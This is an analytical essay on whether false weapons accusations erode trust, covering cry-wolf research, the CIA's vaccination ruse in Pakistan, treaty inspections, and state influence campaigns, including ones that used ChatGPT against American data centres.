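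Part of the explanation is that people don't keep count of false alarms. The average respondent in the south-eastern survey lived in a county with only 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years, and people disagree about which warnings were false. Some count any siren without a visible tornado as a false alarm. Others see a storm that changed direction as a near miss, which may make them more careful next time. The official false-alarm ratio therefore measures something different from the ratio people remember. Laboratory participants know the record far better than residents do because they see many outcomes in quick succession.

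The studies also measure different responses. A person may trust forecasters less and still go to the cellar, because going takes only a few minutes. This is often sensible under the likelihood-ratio rule, since a warning that proves false three times in four still raises the chance of a tornado from almost nothing to one in four.

Together, the studies suggest a modest cry-wolf effect that is easiest to detect when false alarms are very frequent and people can see that they were false. False weapons charges often don't meet the second condition, because some people still believe them.

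### The CIA's vaccination ruse in Pakistan

The best measurement of what happens after a state deceives people, rather than after a forecaster makes an honest mistake, comes from Pakistan. In the summer of 2010 the CIA received intelligence that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, might be living in a compound in Abbottabad. It wanted to compare DNA from the children there with that of bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. The agency recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a vaccination campaign as cover for collecting the DNA.

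In March 2011 Afridi's team began giving hepatitis B vaccine to children in a poor part of the city, and a few weeks later it moved to the suburb where the compound stood. The health workers did not know they were helping a spy agency. It is still unclear whether they obtained any DNA from the compound. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and the *Guardian* revealed the ruse on 11 July.

The Pakistani Taliban, an Islamist insurgent movement, had already been telling people that polio vaccination was a plot to make Muslims infertile. The ruse showed that a vaccinator could be working for the CIA, though it didn't support the infertility claim. The Taliban stepped up their campaign against vaccination, and a religious edict in June 2012 cited Afridi as proof that polio workers could be spies.

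Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, studied the effect using survey records for 18,795 young children. They used a method called *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. The comparison had two parts:

- **Date of birth.** Most Pakistani children who receive the polio vaccine get their first dose within three months of birth. Parents of children born after July 2011 therefore made the decision after the news, while most parents of children born before March had already made it.
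- **District.** Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used the vote for a coalition of Islamist parties in 2008 as a measure of local sympathy for the Taliban. Parents in districts where the coalition did well were more likely to hear the propaganda and to believe it.

Vaccination fell more between the older and younger children in districts where the Islamist vote was high, as expected if the news and the propaganda put parents off. For each standard deviation of extra support for the Islamist parties, the share of children with a first dose of polio vaccine fell by 5.8 percentage points, against an average of 42 per cent. That average is low because the study counted only doses recorded on a vaccination card. For measles vaccine, the share fell by 5.4 points, against an average of 28 per cent. In the journal version, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022) compared districts near the top and bottom of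 the range of Islamist support and put the difference at between 23 and 39 per cent.

Vaccination had not been falling faster in the Islamist districts before the news, so a long-running local decline is unlikely to explain the change. The change also seems to reflect parents' decisions rather than a shortage of vaccinators. Records of polio drives show no reduction specific to those districts, and the Taliban began killing health workers only in July 2012, at the end of the period in which the children studied were born. Parents there also became less likely to consult a trained doctor when a child was ill.

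For two of the three vaccines, the fall was about three points larger for girls than for boys, which fits the rumour that the plot was aimed at girls in particular. Polio cases also rose, by about 0.8 per district for each standard deviation of Islamist support. That is close to a doubling, although the result rests on only four years of data.

The study can't fully separate the effect of the ruse from that of the propaganda that followed it. Vaccination fell more where people got their news from religious leaders or relatives than where they relied on the mainstream media, even though the mainstream media had covered the ruse widely. This suggests that the Taliban's use of the story did more damage than news of the ruse alone. But the measure of news habits is imperfect because it comes from a 2013 survey, taken after the events.

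The method also compares districts with one another, so the main estimate would not capture an equal fall across the whole country. There was little sign of such a fall in the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, where vaccination rates at each age looked much the same before and after the news.

The CIA's ruse led parents to refuse other vaccines, from health workers who had no part in it. In the United States, Black men living near Tuskegee likewise made less use of doctors after the syphilis study there became public, according to research that Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann cite. An intelligence service that poses as doctors, inspectors or aid workers therefore risks their credibility as well as its own. In January 2013 the deans of twelve American schools of public health protested to President Obama, and the White House later announced that the CIA had pledged not to use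 vaccination programmes as cover again.

But this was not strictly a cry-wolf effect, because the CIA had deceived people in secret rather than raised a false alarm about a disease. The exposure of that deception made the Taliban's own false alarm more believable. The accusers in the Korean War similarly supported their charges by pointing to the real crimes of Japan's Unit 731. A government's misconduct can thus help its enemies spread false charges as well as weaken its own true warnings.

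The damage may not have been permanent. The effect was smaller among children born after mid-2012. By then, vaccinators had begun to carry books and videos in which religious authorities endorsed the vaccines. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann think these endorsements may explain the recovery, but they did not test this.

### Do warnings about false news make people doubt true news?

A falsely accused government usually warns the public about disinformation. Such warnings may lower belief in false information but also make people suspicious of accurate information, according to *Striking the balance between fake and real* (2026).

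Researchers tested how messages about misinformation affect belief in true and false claims, with about 2,000 people each in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Some participants saw a fact-check, some saw tips on spotting unreliable news, and some saw a news item about misinformation. All of them then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. In the United States and Poland, most of these messages reduced belief in the false claims, but many also reduced belief in the true ones, by a smaller amount. Among Americans, the statistically significant falls were about 0.1 points on the rating scale for true claims and 0.14 to 0.37 points for false ones. In Hong Kong, neither effect was statistically significant.

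When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, both effects had disappeared. A single message therefore seems to do little lasting harm or good. The experiment can't show what happens to people who hear such warnings every day for years, as many in eastern Europe do.

People are inclined to doubt true news even without a warning. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined the results of 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People were generally good at telling true stories from false ones, but they were better at recognising a false story as false than a true one as true, by about a third of a standard deviation. Most of these experiments did not vary what people had seen before, so the result doesn't show that past falsehoods made them suspicious. It does suggest that a campaign to make the public more sceptical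 may reduce belief in false news but worsen the more common mistake of doubting true news.

In experiments, people found accurate news stories less credible after someone wrongly labelled those particular stories inaccurate. Mitt Romney's blanket reply to Tulsi Gabbard in 2022 risked the same effect.

### How much does a liar gain by crying fake?

Experiments on the liar's dividend have mostly concerned politicians caught in a scandal. In one series of five experiments, more than 15,000 Americans saw reports of real scandals involving four politicians. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as fake news or a *deepfake*, a realistic video or recording made with artificial intelligence. When the report was written, this false denial raised support for the politician by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with saying nothing. In one experiment,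 the share who said they would not support the politician fell from 44 per cent to about a third.

Politicians who faced video evidence gained much less. Only one of four tests with video showed a clear benefit, and in that test the politician blamed political enemies for the supposed fake.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it was too early to conclude that video was safe from false denials, because many of the American participants may have seen the videos before and deepfakes have become more convincing since. Early in 2024 the researchers showed 182 people in Germany a genuine video of one of two American politicians slurring their words, and asked them to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Half then read a statement calling the video a deepfake, and the other half read an apology.

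Participants who read the false denial rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for those who read the apology. They were also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video, but by the study's estimate, this belief explained only about a sixth of the difference in ratings.

The comparison with an apology probably exaggerates the benefit of lying. A politician who apologises admits the offence, and that admission may have lowered the ratings. Unlike the American experiments, the study had no group in which the politician stayed silent, and most of its participants were students. It shows that video evidence doesn't always defeat a false denial, but doesn't overturn the earlier finding that written reports are easier to dismiss.

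Both sets of experiments raise doubts about how the liar's dividend works. In the American series, politicians gained support by denying a scandal even though belief in it did not consistently fall, and claiming that the story was fake was not clearly better than a plain denial. Neither project found that a false denial lowered trust in the media. The liar's dividend is supposed to depend on the public knowing that fakes are common, but a liar may gain from a denial whether or not the public knows this. To show that this knowledge helps the liar, researchers would have to remind only some participants about fakes and then test whether the same denial worked better on them.

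The accused government in a weapons dispute can likewise stay silent, confess or deny the charge. If these results carry over, it can keep much of its support by denying a true charge, even among people who suspect the charge is true. Bashar al-Assad's allies, for example, could keep backing him without believing that the sarin attacks were fabricated.

### From parents and voters to governments

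None of these studies directly tests whether false weapons accusations lead governments to discount true ones. Their participants were members of the public, and none had to judge an accusation made by one state against another.

False alarms could affect officials less than the public, because officials who can check a claim rely less on the accuser's reputation. They have analysts who can examine a new charge on its merits, and they may have satellites or informants of their own. Even so, well-staffed agencies believed Curveball's false story about mobile germ factories. A small country has no means of checking many germ-weapons charges, so it has to decide whether to trust the accuser, much as a parent has to decide whether to trust a vaccinator.

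Other differences could make the effect stronger for weapons alarms than for tornado warnings. A tornado warning proves true or false within an hour, but a weapons alarm may not. People may also suspect that a government raising a weapons alarm wants a war, a motive they wouldn't attribute to a forecaster. Officials can keep records of a false weapons charge for decades. They also have very few cases to judge from, so a single famous failure such as Iraq may count for more than a long record of accurate but forgotten warnings.

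In Pakistan, vaccination fell most in districts where people already sympathised with the Taliban and heard their account of the ruse. The analogy suggests that a false American charge would damage trust most among governments that already distrusted Washington and heard about the charge from Moscow or Beijing. Mercer's theory of reputation supports the same conclusion, but evidence about parents in one country is a weak basis for a rule about states.

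Public opinion also limits what governments can do. A prime minister who believes an intelligence report may still be unable to act on it if voters and members of parliament do not believe it. Experiments on ordinary citizens are therefore more relevant to democracies than they might seem.

A more direct test would present officials with a fictional charge that a country is making germ weapons. Some officials would first read that the accuser had made a false charge ten years earlier. The researchers could vary whether that earlier charge was a lie or an honest mistake, and whether the same intelligence agency was responsible for both charges. All the officials would then estimate the chance that the new charge was true and say whether they would support an inspection. The researchers could compare these estimates with those given by Bayes's rule to see whether officials discounted the charge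 more than the accuser's record justified.

Such an experiment would still remind participants of the earlier charge, which real officials may not think of at all. Historians could avoid this problem by using the method from Pakistan. They could measure how other governments' responses to American weapons charges changed after 2003, and compare that with the change in their responses to charges from countries that had opposed the Iraq war, such as France and Germany. The main difficulty would be that there are few charges to compare, and the strength of their evidence varies greatly.

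## Can inspections and treaty procedures separate false charges from true ones?

A country that cannot check a weapons charge alone can turn to inspectors and treaty procedures. Cuba in 1997 and Russia in 2022 brought complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Georgia let foreign experts into an accused laboratory in 2018. The IAEA sent inspectors to Ukraine in 2022 to look for signs of a dirty bomb, and the OPCW spent years working out who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

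### Cuba's crop pest

On 21 October 1996, an American aircraft built to spray drug crops released a cloud of smoke while flying over Cuba, with permission, from Florida to Grand Cayman. That December, Cuba discovered an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, a tiny insect that ruins vegetable crops, and asked the United States to explain the cloud. American officials answered that the pilot had released smoke so that a nearby Cuban airliner would see the aircraft.

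Cuba was not satisfied, and in April 1997 it told the UN Secretary-General that the United States had used biological weapons. The State Department called the charge "deliberate disinformation". On 30 June, Cuba became the first country to request a formal consultative meeting under Article V. The proceedings were confidential, and the fullest account is by Zanders, who used the meeting's papers.

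BWC members met from 25 to 27 August, with Britain in the chair. Cuba and the United States had part of the first day to argue their cases. Other delegations said they could not judge such a technical matter on the spot, so they got another month to send in comments from their own experts, and twelve states did. In December the chairman reported that "it has not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", and blamed the technical complexity and the passage of time.

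No outside team went to Cuba. Cuba had asked for an investigation, but the United States opposed one because it had already given its explanation. Cuba could also have turned to the Secretary-General's mechanism, since it was alleging the use of a weapon, and the United States could have asked for an independent DNA analysis of the insects. A close match with insects from a neighbouring island would have suggested that they arrived naturally, though it would not have completely ruled out a release from the aircraft. Neither government took these steps or accepted the other's account, and both stopped pursuing the matter.

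### A visit by invitation

In 2018 Georgia responded to Russia's charges about the Lugar Center by letting experts and diplomats from 17 countries visit the laboratory. That December, Georgia and Germany jointly presented a paper on the visit to the other BWC members. According to Sundelson and colleagues, the visitors rejected the claim that the centre did weapons work.

The visitors had no treaty right to enter, so they came with Georgia's permission and at a time it had agreed to. Experts on such a visit can judge whether a laboratory's rooms, equipment and staff fit its stated work, but only for the place they visit and the day they are there.

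Russia did not change its position. In November 2022 its delegation told BWC members that visits of this kind "are programmed in advance by Western countries". The host does control a voluntary visit, which is a fair objection, but it applies to every visit that an accused state agrees to, so Georgia could not have met it by being more open. The visit was more useful to governments that had not made up their minds, because they could now rely on witnesses from 17 countries as well as Georgia's word.

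### Russia's complaint in Geneva

Russia had been publicly accusing Ukraine's laboratories since March 2022, but Zanders found no sign that it consulted Ukraine or the United States before June. On 13 June it sent the United States questions and asked for a reply within ten days. The United States replied on time, saying that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable". It asked for legible copies and promised an answer within 30 days of receiving them. Russia refused, and on 29 June it requested the second formal consultative meeting in the treaty's history.

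The meeting opened on 26 August and resumed from 5 to 9 September, behind closed doors. Delegations from 89 member states took part, as did Syria, which has signed the treaty but not ratified it. According to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022), Russia presented its case on 5 September, Ukraine and the United States responded that day and the next, and 42 states then gave their views.

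Nobody inspected a laboratory, so the delegates had only papers and speeches to judge, though they could check some of the papers. *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Article 5 Formal Consultative Meeting, September 2022* (Liddle, 2022) presents the findings of British government experts. Russia supported its claim about spraying drones with a letter from a Turkish manufacturer, but the manufacturer had written that its drones could not carry such equipment. The experts also cited 32 incidents of anthrax infection in Ukraine since 1997 and a cholera epidemic in 1994 and 1995 as good reason for Ukraine to keep samples of both.

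The United States made a small concession over three American patents for ways of spreading toxins or germs, which Russia had asked about. *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges* (Quinn, 2022) reports that the American delegation pointed out that other countries, including Russia, had issued similar patents, and suggested that members discuss how to deal with such applications.

According to the final report, "no consensus was reached" on the outcome. We can infer almost nothing about the evidence from this, because consensus required both Russia and the countries it was accusing to agree. The Trench's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* calls this requirement a basic flaw in the procedure. A majority vote would not fully solve the problem either, because it would record governments' opinions, which may be politically motivated.

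Britain said that no cause for concern remained. On the last day Belarus criticised the outcome in a statement on behalf of eight countries, including Russia, China and Cuba. Russia had begun circulating a draft before it heard the American and Ukrainian replies. Many other countries, especially in the Non-Aligned Movement, stayed vague or silent. Lentzos and Francese (2023), in *Biological Weapons Convention*, suggest that some were avoiding taking sides, while others may have been protesting against both, so silence cannot count as support for either.

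Russia said that "the overwhelming majority" of its claims had gone unanswered. The meeting did not cover everything Russia raised, partly because Russian delegates kept adding new points. But delegates had expected the discussions to continue after the meeting, as they had in 1997. According to Lentzos and Francese, a late Russian request removed this follow-up from the final report, in return for the line recording that there was no consensus. If Russia had mainly wanted answers, it would have had good reason to keep the follow-up.

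### The vote in the Security Council

On 24 October 2022 Russia lodged a 309-page complaint, the first made under Article VI of the BWC. It attached a draft resolution to set up a commission of inquiry made up of the 15 members of the Security Council, which included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. The commission would have had to report by 30 November, in time for the BWC's next major conference.

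The draft did not specify who would lead the inquiry or how it would gather information. Any visit to a laboratory would have needed Ukraine's consent. In territory Russia had occupied, investigators could not have known whether someone had tampered with a laboratory or its files since the Russian army arrived.

When the Council debated the complaint on 27 October, the disarmament official Adedeji Ebo repeated what the UN had said in March and added that his office would help if the Council opened an inquiry. According to the UN summary of the debate, the elected members held a range of views. Ireland considered an investigation unwarranted, Mexico said the Council needed credible evidence before it could consider one, and Ghana said only independent and impartial investigators could establish the facts in such cases.

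When the Council voted on 2 November, Russia and China supported the resolution, while the United States, Britain and France opposed it and all ten elected members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it.

Zanders reports that the ten had agreed beforehand to abstain together, for different reasons. Some did not want a badly designed commission to become the model for later inquiries. Several said that an accuser should not bring the Council the same evidence that had failed to convince another body. Countries that receive help with their own laboratories worried that the charge would cast suspicion on such projects. Some members had suggested giving the commission a precise mandate, but Russia reportedly did not take up the idea.

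### Did refusing an inquiry have a cost?

China never endorsed Russia's charge, but it called Russia's request "reasonable and legitimate" and said that the Council should not block it. It said a fair and transparent investigation could address the concerns and strengthen the treaty. China also had its own interest in the request, because as a permanent member of the Council it would have had a seat on every later commission built on the same model, including one that investigated China.

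China's argument has some merit, whatever its motives were. No international inspectors examined the Ukrainian laboratories in response to Russia's charge, so when the charge resurfaced in 2026, officials had no inspectors' report to cite. Russia also correctly reminded BWC members that the United States had blocked a plan for verifying the treaty in 2001.

The United States, Britain and France suggested that an inquiry would be pointless because Russia would reject any finding it disliked. They were probably right about Russia, but the report would also have informed the governments that abstained. The commission's design was a better reason to vote no. Its members would have included the accuser and an accused state, and it would have had four weeks to finish. It would therefore probably have ended in another disagreement, which Russia could have presented as further grounds for suspicion.

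Governments that opposed the draft could have offered to replace this commission with a team of scientists from countries outside the dispute, who would visit laboratories away from the front with Ukraine's permission. The war made such a mission dangerous, but the IAEA was sending inspectors to other sites in Ukraine the same week as the vote.

### Three hours at the Review Conference

BWC members hold a review conference about every five years to assess the treaty and plan their work. Sundelson and colleagues measured how much of the ninth conference, held in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022, dealt with Russia's charge. Annie Sundelson listened to all the public recordings and timed every statement about the allegations against Ukraine and Georgia, including indirect references, interruptions and the chair's replies to them. The statements took up 184.95 minutes, or 5.47 per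 cent of the recorded conference.

Discussion of the charge took about as long as one of the conference's 30 scheduled sessions. Russia spoke for 83.5 minutes of that time, Western countries for 46.5 and eastern European countries for 29.2. When delegates argued openly about whether the charge had merit, Russia and China spoke for 49 minutes and those who rejected it spoke for 45. Most of the rejections lasted less than a minute and gave no detailed reasons. Sundelson and colleagues doubt that these rejections persuaded many people, because corrections tend to work better when they explain what really happened.

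The true total was probably higher, since six sessions were wholly or partly closed and nobody recorded the informal talks. But one listener decided which indirect remarks to count. Without comparable figures for earlier conferences, it is also hard to say how unusual it was to spend 5 per cent of the time on a single dispute.

The charge also shaped Russia's proposals for a new form on which states would declare their biological work abroad, and for agreed procedures for investigations under Article VI. Other governments risked lending weight to the charge by accepting these proposals, but refusing risked angering Russia, whose agreement they needed on everything else. The proposal on investigations did address a real gap, because the treaty gives no guidance on how to carry them out.

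Russia in turn resisted other countries' proposals, saying the conference should deal with Russia's concerns first. France, Senegal and Togo wanted an online platform for sharing advice on laboratory safety and security. Panama wanted members to involve women and men equally in work on the treaty. Both proposals ended up in an annex, without a decision.

The conference also failed to agree on its Final Declaration, the part of the final document that reviews the treaty article by article. Russia insisted on wording that showed its concerns remained unresolved. The United States and Ukraine would accept only a note that members had used Articles V and VI that year. With time running out, the president of the conference removed the whole declaration.

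The charge clearly contributed to this last loss, because the governments were arguing about how to describe the charge itself. Its effect on the other two proposals is less certain. The Russian delegate said that Russia had already set out its general position on gender, so it might have opposed Panama's proposal even without the charge. Sundelson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effects of disinformation from those of the war.

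The conference also created a working group to strengthen the treaty and put verification back on the agenda after two decades. Lentzos and Francese describe this as real progress, though Francese was part of the team that ran the conference. They also think Russia's earlier moves at the UN had made the case for stronger verification, even when other countries voted them down.

None of this measures lost trust. Sundelson and colleagues suggest that repeated accusations may sow doubt about whether countries are obeying the treaty, and so weaken the taboo against germ weapons. But they recorded only what delegates said, which may differ from what the delegates believed. Researchers would need to ask delegates how likely they thought the charge was to be true before and after the conference, and how they would treat a similar charge from another country.

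### The talks up to December 2026

A quarrel that began at the conference may have held up more work than the three hours of speeches did. When a NATO representative criticised Russia's "campaign of disinformation", the Russian delegate interrupted and argued that international organisations had no right to speak. Those still waiting to speak lost their turn. At the members' annual meeting in 2023, Russia cited the NATO statement and refused to adopt the rules of procedure unless they barred international organisations and independent groups from speaking. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025), the annual meetings after 2022 did little more than arrange the following year's work.

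The working group had hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but when its December session closed, delegates had only just reached page 21 of a 29-page draft report. Russia's charge was not the only cause of delay. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, blamed much of the repetition in the talks on Iran, which kept proposing changes that no other delegation supported.

In August 2026 delegates made some progress on a body to review new science, but NTI reports that they remained deeply divided over controls on the transfer of materials and technology. The last scheduled session opened on 7 December. In a video message that day, Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). An earlier draft of the report provided for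 another working group on verification, so even an agreed text may lead to more talks rather than to inspectors.

### The search for a dirty bomb

On 23 October 2022, the day before Russia's complaint to the Security Council, its defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, told several Western counterparts that Ukraine was preparing a *dirty bomb*, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. The United States, Britain and France immediately rejected the charge as false, and Ukraine invited the IAEA to check it.

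Ukraine had accepted IAEA inspections years earlier, so the agency did not have to negotiate a mandate. It had visited one of the suspected sites a month before. This time inspectors went to a nuclear research institute in Kyiv, a uranium-processing plant in Zhovti Vody and a rocket factory in Dnipro. On 3 November, eleven days after Shoigu's calls, the IAEA reported that they had received full access and found no sign of undeclared nuclear activities or materials. The inspectors also took environmental samples, and the laboratory results did not change that conclusion.

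The IAEA's monitoring covers uranium, plutonium and thorium, but a dirty bomb could instead contain caesium or cobalt from a hospital or factory. IAEA inspectors could show no sign of undeclared nuclear work at the three sites, but they couldn't show that Ukraine had no dirty bomb anywhere.

Russia did not withdraw the charge. Its deputy ambassador to the UN had already told reporters that he didn't mind if people said Russia was crying wolf, as long as no attack took place. By that reasoning, the absence of a bomb could never count against the warning. The Western governments had also made up their minds before the inspection. But governments that were unsure whom to believe had an inspectors' report within two weeks, whereas no one could give them such a report on the biological laboratories.

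### Naming the attacker in Syria

The OPCW's investigators in Syria received much less cooperation. After Russia's veto ended the joint investigation with the UN in 2017, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the OPCW itself say who was responsible for attacks. Russia opposed the decision but could not veto it. The OPCW then created its Investigation and Identification Team.

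Bashar al-Assad's government refused to let the team into Syria, so the investigators relied on interviews, satellite images, the remains of weapons and samples that others had collected. They named an attacker when they had "reasonable grounds" to believe it was responsible, a lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial. In January 2023 they concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. In 2024 they blamed a mustard gas attack on the Islamic State, one of Assad's enemies, which is evidence against the charge that they set out to convict him.

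Samples helped make up for the lack of access. The OPCW had sampled Syria's chemical stocks when the country gave them up. The earlier joint investigation found matching impurities in the sarin from Khan Sheikhoun, which linked it to the government's production process. Assad's government had also handed over samples from the site that contained sarin, which made it harder to argue that rebels had planted the chemical in the samples.

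Limited or delayed access still left the findings open to criticism. Inspectors never reached Khan Sheikhoun because it was too dangerous, and Russia used this to challenge the findings. They reached the Douma site two weeks after the attack. Two former OPCW employees later disputed the organisation's conclusions about Douma, and Russia publicised their objections.

As The Trench notes, Russia, Iran and China rejected the OPCW's findings on Syria. Most other treaty members were prepared to act on them, and in April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Syria began to cooperate fully only after rebels overthrew Assad.

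### What made a difference

Findings by inspectors or delegates did not lead any accuser in these disputes to withdraw its charge, or any accused government to confess. Inspections were more useful to governments that had not taken sides, and some inspections gave them much better evidence than others.

The IAEA already had a right of access in Ukraine, which saved time, and it finished its visits in eleven days. Cuba's complaint reached a meeting ten months after the flight, and the chairman cited the delay as one reason there was no conclusion. A right of access does not guarantee entry, as Assad showed when he refused to admit the OPCW's team, but a state that has accepted inspections in advance has to explain a refusal.

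Samples also helped, because laboratories can test them without trusting either side. Investigators could link sarin to Syria's stocks, but nobody arranged an independent test of the insects in Cuba. The choice of inspectors mattered too. Russia could dismiss the visitors to the Lugar Center as guests of its opponents, and other countries had reason to distrust a commission on which Russia would sit. Permanent inspectors face similar accusations, but neither side picks them for a particular case.

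With so few cases, it is hard to say which of these features matters most. The search for a dirty bomb also went smoothly because Ukraine wanted the inspectors to come. Syria was a harder test because its government would not let independent staff in, but they had good samples and still reached a finding against it.

The same methods would prove less in a biological laboratory, because finding a germ does not show its purpose. Inspectors would have to compare the stocks with the laboratory's records, ask the staff what the germs were for, and be able to return if the answers did not match what they had found.

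## Are states using claims about the dangers of AI as propaganda?

Governments have also spread alarm about a rival's civilian technology. Russian state media questioned the safety of genetically modified crops and new phone networks, and fake accounts linked to China criticised mineral plants. More recently, similar campaigns have targeted AI, especially data centres, the large buildings of computers that AI systems run on.

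### Crops, phones and rare earths

Early in 2018 researchers counted the articles on seven news websites that contained the word "GMO" (genetically modified organism). According to The Scientist, the American editions of RT and Sputnik produced 34 and 19 per cent of them, more than Fox News, CNN, MSNBC, Breitbart and the Huffington Post combined. The Russian outlets also questioned the safety of GMOs far more often than the American sites did. They took an unusual interest in the subject, but the count doesn't show who ordered the articles or how many of their claims were false.

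RT's American channel then took up 5G, the newest mobile phone network at the time. Broad (2019) reported in the New York Times article *Your 5G Phone Won't Hurt You* that the channel broadcast one programme on 5G's alleged health risks in 2018 and seven in the first months of 2019. The programmes linked 5G signals to brain cancer, infertility and autism, without scientific support. One reporter told viewers that higher frequencies were more dangerous, although they penetrate the skin less. Most of the material came from Americans who had campaigned against wireless technology for years, and one of them told Broad he hadn't known he was on RT.

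In February 2019, while these programmes were running, Vladimir Putin ordered the launch of 5G networks in Russia, so the Russian government probably did not take the warnings on its own channel, RT, seriously. RT's head of communications replied that the American channel covered American concerns, not the roll-out in Russia. The New York Times also had an interest in 5G, because it had recently announced a 5G journalism lab with the phone company Verizon.

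In 2022 the American security firm Mandiant found fake accounts posing as Texans who objected on environmental grounds to a planned rare earths processing plant, according to Defense One's *China's Disinformation Warriors May Be Coming for Your Company* (2022). Some posts warned of cancer, genetic mutations and deformed babies, The Washington Times (2022) reported. Rare earths are metals used in electric vehicles, electronics and weapons, and China produced about 60 per cent of the world's supply in 2021. The United States was paying Lynas, an Australian company, $120 million to build the Texas plant. Mandiant attributed the accounts to DRAGONBRIDGE, its name for a network of thousands of fake accounts that promotes China's political interests. In a text carried by HSToday, Mandiant added that the network soon attacked a Canadian and an American company with similar plans.

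The Australian Strategic Policy Institute had been tracking the same campaign. *The CCP's information campaign targeting rare earths and Australian company Lynas*, by its researcher Zhang (2022), described how the accounts mixed a real dispute with false evidence. People living near Lynas's refinery in Malaysia had protested in 2019 about health and environmental risks, although several reviews, including one by the IAEA, found that the company was following the rules. The fake accounts put photographs of those protests beside pictures of people whose illnesses Lynas had not caused, such as a child exposed to pollution from a mine in Guatemala.

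The operators were also careless. They invited people to protests planned for three years earlier, and sent complaints to Mark Lynas, an environmental writer with no connection to the company. Few real people responded, though the writer of one investment account was shocked to hear of the supposed pollution.

### The accounts that OpenAI banned

On 10 June 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it had banned two groups of users who were probably in China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls the first group's work the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. Its operators gave ChatGPT instructions in Chinese but asked for much of the text in English. They hid their location because OpenAI does not allow access from China. OpenAI thinks they probably belonged to a social media team at a private technology company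 that worked for provincial governments. The report cites no order from the central government.

The operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds and wrote short comments about electricity bills, claiming that data centres and AI were driving up demand and that ordinary households would end up paying. They also asked ChatGPT for comic strips, based on an article from a real regional newspaper, about rising prices in *capacity auctions*, in which a power grid's operator pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks. Accounts on X that OpenAI considers probably fake then posted this material beside links to real news stories. One of their hashtags was #datacentersuccess, although the campaign opposed data centres.

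The operators also used ChatGPT to edit their work reports, which explain how they tried to make fake accounts last. One report about Facebook recommended giving accounts believable personalities through posts about daily life, keeping backup accounts, and having the accounts respond to one another in ways that looked natural. Besides its work on data centres, the team invented Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students and mothers, who urged a former Chinese police officer to criticise the country on YouTube, and it tried to harass Chinese dissidents.

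OpenAI calls the second group's work "Tech and Tariffs". These operators produced cartoons and comments attacking American tariffs as a bid for technological dominance, and specified that the cartoons show Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. They used vocabulary resembling that of China's police. One called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a site with comments. OpenAI could not determine which institution the operators worked for.

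A separate set of X accounts spread the claims about stolen data. From late 2025, people posing as ChatGPT users wrote that someone had compromised their data and that their lives had suffered for it. OpenAI says this was "entirely false". It found no sign that the operators had written these posts with ChatGPT, so it linked them to "Tech and Tariffs" through the accounts' behaviour. Some of the accounts reposted that group's material, and accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. The accounts quoting it were all new and had few or no followers. This is reasonable evidence of a single operation, though weaker than a record of the operators' ChatGPT prompts would be. The evidence that the claims were false is mainly OpenAI's word, and OpenAI would have had a great deal to lose if they had been true.

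OpenAI put the activity in Category One, the lowest rating on its scale for reach. That means the posts stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond the operation's own accounts. Most drew little or no response. The low rating is more credible because a larger campaign would have made OpenAI's warning about foreign interference more impressive.

OpenAI also compared the campaign with the attacks on rare-earth companies, noting that China's leaders had named both industries as national priorities shortly beforehand. The timing proves little, since the claims about stolen data also followed a new round of American tariffs. The timing evidence is stronger for rare earths, because the fake accounts posted more often after Lynas announced its Pentagon contract.

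OpenAI can detect only operators who use its products, so there may be more such campaigns than it found. It had reported in February that a Chinese programme of "cyber special operations" favoured Chinese models running on the operators' own computers, which would leave no trace in OpenAI's records. But some accounts of the known campaigns exaggerate them. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from the Washington research institute FDD, says some of the content warned of blackouts, which OpenAI's report does not mention.

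### Two hundred accounts on X

On 27 August 2026, X said it had identified 200,000 accounts suspected of belonging to Chinese influence operations. About 200 of them had posted about AI and energy. They wrote that AI strained the power grid and raised bills, and shared cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense, according to the Axios report *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026).

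X's announcement may not be independent confirmation of OpenAI's findings, because the two companies may have been looking at some of the same accounts. OpenAI had already described cartoons on X about electricity bills, and both companies wrote of attempts to "manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI".

Both companies also have a stake in the dispute. OpenAI needs data centres to train and run its models, and X belongs to Elon Musk, whose AI businesses also depend on them. Outsiders can read the posts but can't see the account records behind OpenAI's attribution. These are good reasons to want confirmation from someone without a stake, though they don't make the findings wrong.

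In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, 61 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 12 percentage points more than in February and March. The 200 accounts probably caused little of that increase, but some politicians and investors have used claims of foreign influence against American critics of data centres.

### What Alethea found

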